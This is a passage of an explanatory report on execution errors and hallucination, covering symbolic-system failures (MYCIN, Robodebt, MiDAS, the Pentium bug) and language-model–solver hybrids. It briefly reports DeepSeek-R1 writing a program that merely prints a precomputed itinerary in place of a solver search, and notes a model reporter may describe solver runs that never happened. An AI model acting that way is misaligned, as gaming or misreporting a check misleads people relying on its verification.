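There are good reasons to think that execution errors and factual errors have different causes. In the running-total task, the prompt contained all the necessary information, and written reasoning let models do far more steps, but reasoning cannot reveal a stranger's birthday. Larger Qwen3 models executed more steps with the same information, whereas the larger of the two gpt-oss models that Dasu and colleagues compared treated nonexistent packages as real about as often as the smaller one. Errors in steps also become more likely as a task gets longer, while the lower limit that Kalai and colleagues derived for factual errors depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text.

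There is also evidence that execution error and hallucination have a lot in common. Planted wrong totals made models worse at updating a sum. Similarly, Simhi and colleagues found that models were worse at recalling facts they knew when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions.

In both cases, the right information can be present without reaching the output. Dai and Fan, for example, examined six open models that had passed their counting limits, and found that signals in the early layers still rose with the true count, even though the answers were wrong. (Adding numbers and recognising names do use different circuits, but different kinds of fact may use different circuits too, so this settles little.)

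The evidence fits a distinction between missing and mishandled information better than one between wrong facts and wrong steps. A model that invents a birthday it never learned is missing information, while one that gets a running total wrong has mishandled numbers in its prompt. When a model gets a fact wrong that it can usually recall, it has also mishandled information, even though most people would call the error a hallucination. This is largely an inference from behaviour, as none of these experiments compares wrong facts with wrong steps inside the same model.

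In the refund example, the model that restates the 3-hour rule but then gets the delay wrong has mishandled information it was given. The made-up 5-hour rule could come from either cause, and rewording the question can help tell which.

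## Can a symbolic system be confidently wrong?

The rule base applies its outdated 4-hour limit with faultless logic and returns "no refund" without any sign of a problem. Symbolic systems can fail this way because their guarantee, soundness, is narrower than the word suggests.

### What soundness guarantees

A system of rules is sound if every conclusion it derives is true in every situation in which all its premises are true. Logicians write this as

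if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ

Here Γ is the set of premises and φ is the conclusion. Γ ⊢ φ means that the rules can derive φ from Γ, and Γ ⊨ φ means that φ is true in every possible situation where everything in Γ is true. In the refund example, Γ contains "refund if and only if delay > 180" and "delay = 205", and φ is "refund".

This definition requires conclusions to follow from the premises, but it doesn't require the premises to match the airline's actual conditions. If somebody replaces 180 with 240, the same sound system derives "no refund". That conclusion is true in every situation where the limit is 240 minutes and the delay is 205, but it is false here because the airline's actual limit is 180 minutes.

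(Philosophers also call an argument "sound" when its logic is valid *and* its premises are true. A sound solver offers only the valid logic, and the double meaning may be one reason people expect more.)

Contradictory premises are worse than false ones because every conclusion follows from them. Suppose somebody adds the new 3-hour rule but forgets to delete the 4-hour rule. For a delay of 205 minutes, the premises can't all be true. To test whether a refund follows, a solver adds "no refund" to the premises, finds that the statements can't all be true together, and reports that a refund follows. If it added "refund" instead, it would report that "no refund" follows, and both derivations would be valid.

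A sound system therefore guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. Soundness is a property of the rules themselves, so the program and the chip that carry them out must also be correct.

### A missing premise

MYCIN was an early expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge. It advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis by matching facts about a patient against a collection of rules. McCarthy (1984) reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that it scored better than practising physicians in its intended use, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

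McCarthy describes what happens when a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. MYCIN held information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but it had no rule about this danger because it could not represent illness or death.

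In ordinary logic, anything that follows from true premises is true, however many other truths one leaves out. "Tetracycline kills this bacterium" remains true whether or not the system contains a rule about diarrhoea. A missing premise can still make a sound system wrong if the list of recommendations is treated as complete, so that any treatment not on it is assumed to be unnecessary.

MYCIN attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, but a measure of how likely it is that a patient has a particular bacterium doesn't show whether the treatment is incomplete. McCarthy expected that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. MYCIN never went into production use. McCarthy also complained more broadly that expert systems usually don't recognise their own limitations, and people now make much the same complaint about language models.

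### Absent, therefore false

Many databases and rule systems explicitly treat whatever they do not contain as false. This is the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named in 1978. Suppose an airline has a table of the flights that left late on a particular day:

| Flight | Delay in minutes |
|---|---|
| 118 | 205 |
| 240 | 40 |

A program answers refund questions with two rules:

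- If the table has a row for the flight with a delay of more than 180, return "refund".
- Otherwise, return "no refund".

The program returns "refund" for flight 118 and "no refund" for flight 240. Flight 305 has no row, so the program returns "no refund" for it too. If the table lists every late flight, all three answers are right. But if flight 305 left 4 hours late and its record failed to upload, the last answer is false and identical to the correct answer for flight 240. Without the closed-world assumption, the program could only return "unknown" for flight 305.

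When somebody adds the missing row, the answer changes from "no refund" to "refund". In ordinary logic, a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one, so the earlier answer must have depended on an unwritten premise that the table was complete. "No refund" followed correctly from the rows and that premise.

The assumption that anything missing from the records is false is often sensible. A traveller who finds no 09:00 flight to Oslo in an airline's timetable can safely conclude that there isn't one. The assumption becomes dangerous when a record can be missing for reasons unrelated to the question.

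Michigan's automated system for unemployment insurance, MiDAS, made a similar inference from silence. It launched in October 2013 and used logic trees, which are branching sequences of rules, to help identify fraud. The Sixth Circuit, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), describes how a claimant's failure to return a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. According to an opinion from the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan, claimants had ten days to reply, and not everyone the system accused received a questionnaire. A missing reply could therefore mean that the claimant had something to hide, had moved, or had never received the questionnaire.

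### A wrong rule applied faithfully

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and its central rule was simple arithmetic.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods. The system compared these figures with what the person had reported. If the two differed and the person did not supply details explaining why, the system divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period. If this average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system raised a debt.

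Suppose someone is out of work for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$600 in each. They then find a job, stop claiming, and earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. Under a made-up but typical rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in a fortnight. This person earned nothing while claiming, so they have no debt to repay.

The employer reported A$13,000 for the whole year. Dividing by 26 gives A$500 a fortnight, which is A$350 above the limit and would reduce the benefit by A$175. Over the 13 fortnights of benefit, the debt comes to 13 × 175 = A$2,275. Every step of the calculation is correct, but the person did not earn A$500 in any fortnight of the year.

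The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 its analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the people affected could still have owed a debt of a different size. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, also examined a pilot of the scheme. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces its conclusion that 60% of the planned interventions could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

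According to the Commission, the government eventually repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Federal Court of Australia gives slightly higher totals in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which states that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

In this report's terms, the averaging was a specification error, like the outdated 4-hour limit. Averaging had been reasonable in its earlier, limited use, when staff usually applied it with the recipient's agreement and had other evidence that the income was regular. Robodebt applied the same formula without those conditions.

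The scheme may also have contained execution errors. In early 2017 a whistleblower at the welfare agency reported that the system sometimes counted income twice because it misidentified employers, and that it miscalculated how much benefit people had received. But the scheme would have produced the A$2,275 debt even without execution errors.

MiDAS applied a similar rule in Michigan. A claimant might earn US$6,500 in the first 5 weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other 8 weeks. Averaged over the quarter, the wages come to US$500 a week, so the claimant appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages.

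The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reported on 14,454 fraud cases that the computer had identified and that staff had then played some part in. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals, nearly 5,000 cases. In another 5% of the reversals, there had been no overpayment, which a finding of fraud requires.

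Other estimates of MiDAS's error rate are much higher. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that a state review of some of them found 93% to be wrong. That state review probably covered cases the computer had decided alone, since the agency went through more than 20,000 of those in 2016. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives an error rate of 92%, but this comes from appeals, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

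A reversal does not always show that the claimant was innocent, either. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied wages for each week, and employers often did not. Some of the reversed findings may therefore have been true, even though the averages could not support them.

### Faulty machinery

A system can also have true premises and sound rules but run on a program or chip that executes the rules incorrectly.

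The best-known case is Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that it sometimes divided incorrectly. The division circuit looked up each part of its answer in a built-in table, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. Most divisions never reached those entries, but the chip gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Multiplying that quotient by 3,145,727 gave a result that was too small by 256. The chip reported no error, and the wrong quotient had as many digits as a correct one.

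Every affected Pentium made the same mistakes because the fault was in the design. A single damaged chip is harder to catch. In 2021 engineers at Facebook (now Meta) described a processor core, one of the computing units on a chip, that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used this result to work out the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty and the data went missing. The core got some very similar calculations right.

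Google's engineers reported the same year that they were finding a few such cores in every several thousand machines. One core made encryption errors that cancelled out when it decrypted the text, so a test that encrypted and decrypted a message on that core would have returned the original. Decrypting the same text on any other core produced gibberish.

The programs that do the reasoning have bugs too. In 2020 Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su tested two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4, by swapping operators in existing formulas, for instance replacing "greater than" with "less than". When the solvers disagreed about whether the new formula could be true, at least one had to be wrong. Developers confirmed 819 bugs, including 184 soundness bugs, where a solver gives a definite but wrong answer.

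A proof checker has a narrower job than a solver. It checks each step of a finished proof against a fixed set of rules. Designers usually put this checking into a small core program called a kernel, so that a bug elsewhere can't make it accept a false theorem. Kernels can still contain bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past errors in the proof checker, formerly called Coq, that allowed a user to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so such a bug would let someone "prove" anything, though triggering one usually takes a contrived proof.

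Unlike Robodebt's averaging, these are execution errors. The procedure called for a division or a valid deduction, and the machinery performed it wrongly.

### When the system stops or has no verdict

Symbolic systems also fail in ways that nobody can mistake for an answer. A program that has to divide by zero raises an exception, which halts it with an error message unless the programmer has written code to handle it. A solver that exceeds its time limit stops, and many solvers can return "unknown" as well as "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when somebody entered a bacterium it had no record of, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease. The cholera case was more dangerous because MYCIN did have a record of the bacterium, so nothing stopped it from recommending only half the treatment.

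Some failures to answer are unavoidable. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program existed, and call it H. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts:

- If H returns "stops", D runs for ever.
- If H returns "runs for ever", D stops.

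H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist. Any real program for this task must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer, and a sound program gives no answer in those cases.

This limit affects ordinary mathematical questions. With enough time and memory, a solver can always settle statements like the refund rule, which only compare numbers. But no general method can decide whether equations that multiply unknowns together have whole-number solutions. For example, x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has a solution, but nobody found one until 2019, and each of the three numbers has 17 digits. A solver with an hour to search would almost certainly have returned "unknown".

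Other questions are answerable in principle, but only with an impractical amount of computation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key, and count "I don't know" as a valid answer.

A solver's signal that it has no answer helps only if the next program passes it on. Suppose a refund program uses a solver to check whether a passenger qualifies, and follows the rule "if the solver returns yes, pay; otherwise, refuse". If the solver times out and signals that it has no answer, the passenger still receives a confident "no". An unreturned questionnaire in Michigan became a finding of fraud for much the same reason.

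### Are the silent cases hallucinations?

The case for calling them hallucinations is straightforward. A Robodebt notice stated that a particular person owed a particular amount. The claim was often false and carried no sign of doubt, which is all the working definition requires. Many MiDAS findings also fit the part of the definition covering unsupported claims.

The main argument against calling this a hallucination is that the system invented nothing. The A$2,275 debt comes from a real tax record and a formula that officials chose, and anyone with both could reproduce it, whereas nobody can trace a model's made-up 5-hour refund rule to a source. Researchers who define hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source would find the system faithful to its rules.

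The label "hallucination" could also shift responsibility from people to a machine, and it would describe this case very poorly. In 2014 a government lawyer advised that debts derived from averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the Commission found that officials later concealed this advice.

Averaging produced fortnightly earnings that nobody had received, which weakens the claim that nothing was invented. The Royal Commission objected that the scheme credited many people with earnings for periods in which they had none. The system replaced missing information with a plausible value, which is roughly what a language model does when it makes up a birthday.

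An output can be a hallucination even when its source is traceable. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of error in language models, because a model may repeat falsehoods from its training text. Even if someone could find the web page a misconception came from, most researchers would still call the model's confident repetition of it a hallucination.

On balance, the false debts and the wrong quotient are hallucinations under the working definition. MYCIN is a borderline case, because its recommendation is dangerously incomplete but may not contain a false statement. The labels "specification error" and "execution error" are more useful than "hallucination" for repairing these systems, because they indicate whether to change the rule or the machinery that runs it.

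Robodebt and language models still differ in where their guessing comes from. People wrote the rule that made Robodebt guess at fortnightly incomes, whereas a language model can develop a tendency to guess during training without anyone having decided that it should.

### The database and the calculator

A system that Kalai and colleagues describe as free of hallucination is a useful test of this difference. It combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and returns "I don't know" when neither applies.

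The example from Kalai and colleagues proves that a system without hallucinations can exist, but only if its stored answers are true and its calculator works. Their sample question, about the chemical symbol for gold, is convenient because the answer will not change. If the database also contained "What is the airline's refund limit?" with the answer "4 hours", the system would have been right until the airline changed the limit and confidently wrong afterwards. A calculator running on an early Pentium would have got some divisions wrong. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text in this part of their argument, so it is fair to assume a correct database too, but somebody has to maintain a real one.

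Whether the system gives false answers depends more on its rule for unlisted questions than on its database. If the designer replaced "I don't know" with the closed-world assumption, the same records would produce false answers. Asked whether flight 305 was late, the system would return "no" because it had no record of a delay, even if the flight had been late. The example system avoids hallucination because it abstains whenever it has no stored answer or valid calculation, but a designer could just as easily build a symbolic system that doesn't abstain.

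Abstaining so often makes the system far less useful, because it can't answer a question that differs from its stored ones in any way its designer did not anticipate. A more flexible system would need a method for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and that method could make mistakes.

### Finding the rule and correcting it

A symbolic system's rules are explicit, so someone who finds a wrong one can correct it for every future case. Changing 240 to 180 in the refund rule base corrects the answer for every passenger. A language model has no single rule to change, and a correction that works for one wording of a question may not work for another.

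Explicit rules can also help to identify past victims. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia distinguished people with such debts from people whose debts rested on payslips, bank statements and similar evidence. To decide which debts to cancel, the government needed to know only how the department had calculated each one, not what each person had earned.

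This works only if people can see the rules and are willing to act on what they find. In Michigan, the notices did not explain why the system had flagged claimants for suspected fraud, so they could not easily challenge the finding. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that governments let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. But secrecy was only part of the problem in Australia. The department knew about the inaccurate results in 2014, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts, yet the scheme continued until November 2019.

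Tracing an answer back to its rules can also fail to reveal that a rule is missing. MYCIN could explain its reasoning so that a physician could decide whether to accept it. For the cholera patient, the explanation would presumably have listed accurate rules about a bacterium and an antibiotic, but the physician would have had to notice without its help that none of them dealt with keeping the patient alive.

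Correcting a rule does not undo the decisions already made under it. In June 2026, more than six years after Robodebt ended, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, but its staff were still reviewing old cases in May 2017. To decide the averaging cases correctly, the agency needed wages for each week, which it often could not get from employers.

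## Does joining a language model to a solver remove either failure?

A language model given the 3-hour rule can still get the delay wrong. A working solver won't make that mistake, but it can't read a passenger's message. Joining the two removes many of the model's execution errors, but the model can still make others when it translates the message into the solver's input. The solver also can't distinguish an invented fact in that input from a real one.

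### The case for hybrids

A valid deduction stays valid when the names in it change. Belle and Marcus suspect that language models do not work this way, and that they do well on problems like those in their training data but struggle with slight variations. They conclude that a logic solver separate from the model is unavoidable.

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) state in *LOGIC-LM* that the solver's reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful to the premises as long as the formalisation is correct, because a deterministic program carries it out. In one of their problems, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a show if and only if she binge-watches it. She has not downloaded *Black Mirror*. GPT-4 translated these statements into formulas, and the system answered that *Black Mirror* is not popular. This takes two steps, first deducing that Karen does not binge-watch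 the show and then that it is not popular. A sound solver can't make a mistake at either step, whereas a language model could.

This advantage should matter more as deductions get longer. On ProofWriter, a set of deduction puzzles, Logic-LM's lead over a model that reasoned in words grew from 7.1% on puzzles that needed no deduction to 39.4% on those that needed up to five steps.

Sun and Meel (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *SAT-RL*, where they say that language models still struggle as constraints interact and the number of possibilities grows. They used reinforcement learning to train models to call a solver over several turns, which substantially improved the models' results on logic tasks, including kinds of task that were not in the training.

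### Formalising, solving and reporting

Each of Logic-LM's three stages (formalising, solving and reporting) can introduce its own errors.

When a language model formalises a problem, it can make a syntax error, which leaves the solver unable to process the formula. GPT-4 once wrote `Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9`, which broke the grammar of the formal language. The model can also make an error of meaning, where the formula is grammatical but does not match the problem. In another of Pan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote `Dan > Eve`. The reversed inequality in the refund example is the same kind of error. A solver reports syntax errors but usually not errors of meaning.

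*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct formalisation by the cases it allows. In the refund example, a case is a delay paired with a decision. A formula is sound for a text if every case it allows is one the author intended, and complete if it allows every intended case. (This is soundness of a translation, not of a solver.) Three versions of the refund rule show the difference:

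- "If delay > 180, then refund" is complete but unsound, because it also allows a refund after a delay of 10 minutes.
- "Refund and delay > 180" is sound but incomplete, because it rules out a punctual flight with no refund.
- "Refund if and only if delay > 180" is both.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that a model may also omit part of the text. Or the text may be too ambiguous to have a single right formula, as with the word "leaves" in the refund rule. The model then has to choose one meaning, and the solver receives only that one.

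The solving stage causes few failures by comparison. Solvers have bugs and can run out of time, but the problems in these tests are small. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 4,600 programs written by GPT-4 with a limit of 30 seconds each, and only two timed out.

The reporting step can turn a correct solver result into a wrong answer. For a puzzle about the ages of vehicles, the solver might return `convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3`, where 1 means the oldest. A reporter that took 1 to mean the newest would wrongly name the minivan as the oldest. Pan and colleagues built one reporter from fixed rules and another from a language model. A language model used as a reporter can misstate the solver's result or describe a solver run that never happened.

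### The accuracy formula

The overall accuracy of such a system depends on how many formalisations run and how many of those give the right answer. Some systems also have a fallback for problems where the formalisation fails. Logic-LM's fallback is to let the model reason in words. The formula is

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × f

Here r is the share of formalisations that run, a is the share of those that give the right answer, and f is the accuracy of the fallback on the remaining problems. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) uses the version without a fallback, r × a.

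Pan and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 show how much each part contributes. FOLIO contains logic problems that experts wrote in natural wording, and AR-LSAT contains analytical questions from the American law school admission test.

| | FOLIO | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Formalisations that run (r) | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| Right answers among those (a) | 80.4% | 60.0% |
| Problems solved through the solver (r × a) | 64.2% | 19.6% |
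| Problems solved through the fallback | 14.7% | 23.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 78.9% | 43.0% |

More than half of Logic-LM's correct answers on AR-LSAT therefore came from the model reasoning in words, with no solver involved. Solving the formula for f gives about 35%, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored when it reasoned in words on the whole test. An overall score of 43% says little about the solver route unless one also knows r and a. (GPT-4 is now very old, so these figures are history, but the calculation applies to any system of this type.)

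Even a perfect r does not show that the formalisations are correct. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial true-or-false problems, every one of GPT-4's formalisations ran, but only 83.2% of the answers were right. The same model reached 98.8% by reasoning in words. The solver presumably drew valid conclusions from its premises each time, so nearly all the wrong answers must have come from faulty premises, none of which triggered an error message.

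The value of a is also inflated, because it is based on right answers rather than right formulas. FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a wrong formula will sometimes lead to the right answer.

Both r and a depend on the formal language the model writes. Beiser and colleagues tested seven models on two problem sets and found an average accuracy of 65% with first-order logic but 46% with Pyke, a language of if-then rules. These problems were all easy for the solvers, so most of the gap presumably came from translation.

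### Programs that run and are still wrong

If syntax errors were the main obstacle, preventing them should fix most of the failures. In *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, Chen (2025) tried this with small models on yes-or-no questions such as "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?" One model wrote down relevant facts and rules, and another translated them for the solver Clingo. As the translator wrote, a program blocked every token that would break Clingo's grammar. For example, if only `True` or `False` could follow an equals sign, the translator had to pick one.

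| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, unrestricted translation | 48.5% | 33.7% | 17.8% |
| Solver, forced valid syntax | 54.5% | 44.0% | 1.5% |
| Model reasoning in words | 60.6% | 38.8% | 0.6% |

Forcing valid syntax almost eliminated missing answers, and accuracy rose by 6 percentage points. But wrong answers rose by about 10 points, so most of the missing answers seem to have become wrong answers, which the system doesn't flag as failures. Chen also used a different model as translator in the restricted version, so the syntax restriction may not explain all of the change.

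Chen attributes the remaining gap to errors of meaning. Some formulas were reasonable alone but inconsistent with each other. For example, one premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which the solver can't compare.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found much the same with stronger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning trips and solving logic puzzles. The models wrote either ordinary Python programs or programs that called the solver Z3. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model received a message saying so and could revise the program up to five times.

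Revision removed most of the syntax errors and most of the cases with no plan. It could not fix wrong plans, because a program that returns a plan triggers no message. Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 programs with semantic errors by hand and found that most had defined a constraint wrongly. One had treated a start time as an end time, so the solver found a schedule that fit the wrong time.

Accuracy was also lower on longer problems. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, accuracy on the 20% of problems with the most constraints was less than half that on the 20% with the fewest. Pan and colleagues had expected formalisation to stay about equally hard as the reasoning became more complex. Their results are compatible with these, because a long deduction can start from a short text, whereas a problem with more constraints requires more translation. By the horizon formula, a model that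 translates each constraint correctly 98% of the time would get every constraint right in 82% of problems with 10 constraints, but in only 45% of problems with 40. Translation is itself a procedure with many steps, so the model can make execution errors there too.

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes bypassed the solver by working out a trip in its own reasoning and then writing a program that just printed the itinerary, with no constraints or search. Such a program runs without error, but it offers no more assurance than the model's own answer.

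Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, argue that a wrong formula does more harm than an untranslated sentence. Their system therefore translates into formulas only the sentences it can translate confidently and leaves the rest in ordinary language. No solver can process this mixture, so a language model does the reasoning and Pan and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies.

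### Using the solver to reject formulas

A solver can expose some errors of meaning if we know what a correct result should look like. Each AR-LSAT question has exactly one right option, so if the solver finds that none or several fit the formulas, the formalisation must be wrong. Ni and colleagues built a system around this check. It drafts 20 plans for translating a question, writes a program from each, discards those that don't select exactly one option, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

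With GPT-4, this system reached 78.4% on AR-LSAT without any fallback, compared with 19.6% for Logic-LM. Most of the gain came from discarding programs. Without that step, the system reached only 45.1% with 20 attempts. Repairing syntax helped less reliably. In a test with GPT-4o and a single attempt per question, a third round of repairs raised the share of programs that ran from 97.4% to 97.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.7% to 36.5%.

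With GPT-4, the system still failed on 51 of the 230 questions. It gave no answer on 19, because no program survived, and a wrong answer on the other 32. The uniqueness check can't catch a wrong formula that singles out one option. For instance, it would miss the reversed refund rule, because "refund if and only if delay < 180" gives a single, wrong answer for a delay of 205 minutes.

### Do strong models still need a solver?

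The benefit in accuracy shrinks as models improve. Ni and colleagues also tried their method with newer models:

| Model | Reasoning in words | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

Kimi-K2.5 did not improve, but it had almost no room to do so. Ni and colleagues found eight wrong labels and one mismatched question among the 230, so a flawless system would score only about 96% on the original test.

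In Amonkar and colleagues' experiments, answering directly beat using a solver in 15 or 16 of 24 combinations of model and task (the paper gives both totals). The prompts were deliberately simple, so a more elaborate system might have done better.

Whether a solver helps depends on the type of problem as well as the model. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that solvers helped only when a problem stated nearly all the information needed but required a large search. GPT-4o did better without a solver on short deductions. On hard logic-grid puzzles, which require trying possibilities and backing out of dead ends, even the much smaller CodeLlama-13B could beat GPT-4o when given a solver and a suitable example to copy.

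This fits the division of labour between the model and the solver. A solver avoids the errors that a language model has many chances to make in a large search, but it can't supply unstated assumptions.

### Code written and code run

A hybrid might do better because formal notation helps the model reason, or because a separate program carries out the steps. Gasparro and Ciancarini tested these explanations separately in *Operability as Structural Grounding*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet mazes in which it had to collect keys before it could pass through matching doors. In one condition, the model reasoned in prose. In another, it wrote a search program and then worked out, without running it, what path it would produce. In the third, a computer ran the program and returned the result. They repeated the experiment with job-scheduling problems, where the model wrote logic programs for Clingo.

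| Task | Prose | Code written but not run | Code run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (45 trials per condition) | 71% | 56% | 100% |
| Schedules (30 trials per condition) | 23% | 13% | 97% |

Writing code without running it did not help. It may have hurt, but the samples are too small to establish that. In the mazes, the model often wrote a correct search program and then gave a path that the program would not have produced. This is a clear execution error, because the model had the right procedure and failed to carry it out. Running the program removed the error.

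The 97% and 13% for schedules aren't directly comparable, because the model had up to three attempts when its code was run and only one otherwise. Its first attempt with code succeeded 47% of the time, which is still well above 13%. Many of the faulty programs had incomplete rules against two jobs using a machine at once, and the model usually corrected the overlaps after receiving feedback about them. Clingo can't enforce a rule that the model left out, so this feedback presumably relied on a check that already contained the correct rule. Amonkar and colleagues' models had no such check during revision, which would explain why their wrong plans weren't corrected.

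Newer models did better on harder mazes, but not in every condition. Gemini 3 Flash solved all ten mazes in each condition, but when its code was not run, its paths were on average 4% longer than the shortest route, even though the search method it had written always finds the shortest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved eight of ten in prose and all ten when its code was run. When it had to trace its code without running it, it reached its output limit on every maze and gave no answer.

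Gasparro and Ciancarini call these failures "epistemic hallucinations" because the model can't distinguish a key it has collected from one it could plausibly have collected. But the maze contains all the information needed, so "execution error" is the better term here. They acknowledge that they did not test invented facts about the world, so their results don't show whether running code would help with those.

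### What a checked proof establishes

Hybrid systems offer their strongest guarantee in formal mathematics. A language model writes a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. Wrong guesses by the model don't undermine the guarantee, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. But the checker verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

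*Sage* (2026) describes a translation that drops the requirement that a number be the smallest. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest whole number above 1 that divides 91, which is 7. If the formal statement requires only *some* whole number above 1 that divides 91, then 91 also satisfies it, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Errors like this occur even in the reference material that researchers use to test AI systems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used AI agents to audit a set of programming tasks with formal specifications in Lean. The agents flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications as buggy at least once, and 21 of those were based on a misreading of the task's description. Some descriptions were themselves unclear. One required dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without specifying whether a single-digit month was acceptable. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*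 (2026) notes, as software engineers have long known, that an error in a specification can be as dangerous as a bug in the program.

A second translation offers only partial protection. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a method that turns a text into logic, the logic back into words, and those words into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions match. Rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. But a mistake can pass if the later translations preserve it. If the model mistakenly writes "delay < 180", turns that into "a refund is due for delays under 3 hours", and formalises the sentence accurately, the two formulas will match. Comparing the back-translated words with the original text would help here, though *FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation can also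 hide an error.

Only the author of a text knows exactly what it was meant to allow, so *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* concludes that no program can automatically check a formalisation against that intention.

### What is removed, moved and left

| Stage | Removed | Moved here | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising | Nothing | Slips in copying values, translating rules and doing sums before the solver starts | Invented facts, misread or ambiguous text |
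| Solving | The model's slips in deduction, search and arithmetic | Nothing | Solver bugs and time limits |
| Reporting | Free-form misstatements, if fixed rules produce the report | Nothing | Misstated results, if a language model writes the report |

Whether a solver removes a particular execution error depends on how much of the work the model hands to it. The refund formalisation in the first section contained "delay = 205", which the language model computed before the solver started. If the model makes an execution error and gets 2 hours 25 minutes, it writes "delay = 145". The solver then starts from a specification error and derives "no refund" without making any mistake itself.

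To remove the error, the model has to pass the clock times to the solver and let it do the subtraction. In minutes from midnight, 22:40 is 1,360 and 02:05 is 125. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the delay is 125 + 1,440 − 1,360, or 205 minutes. If the model omits the 1,440 from the formula it gives the solver, the solver will return −1,235 minutes, which is the same date bug as in the conventional program.

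The made-up 5-hour rule is harder to get rid of. In most of these tests the problem text contains every fact and rule, so the model can misread them but has little reason to invent any. Chen's questions, however, required the model to supply the premises about Pollock and Leonardo itself. In a refund system that works this way, the model could give the solver "refund if and only if delay > 300", and the solver would apply it exactly as it would apply the real rule. Giving the model the airline's current conditions would reduce the risk, but the grounding would then come from the document, with or without a solver.

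## What new failures arise where the neural and symbolic parts meet?

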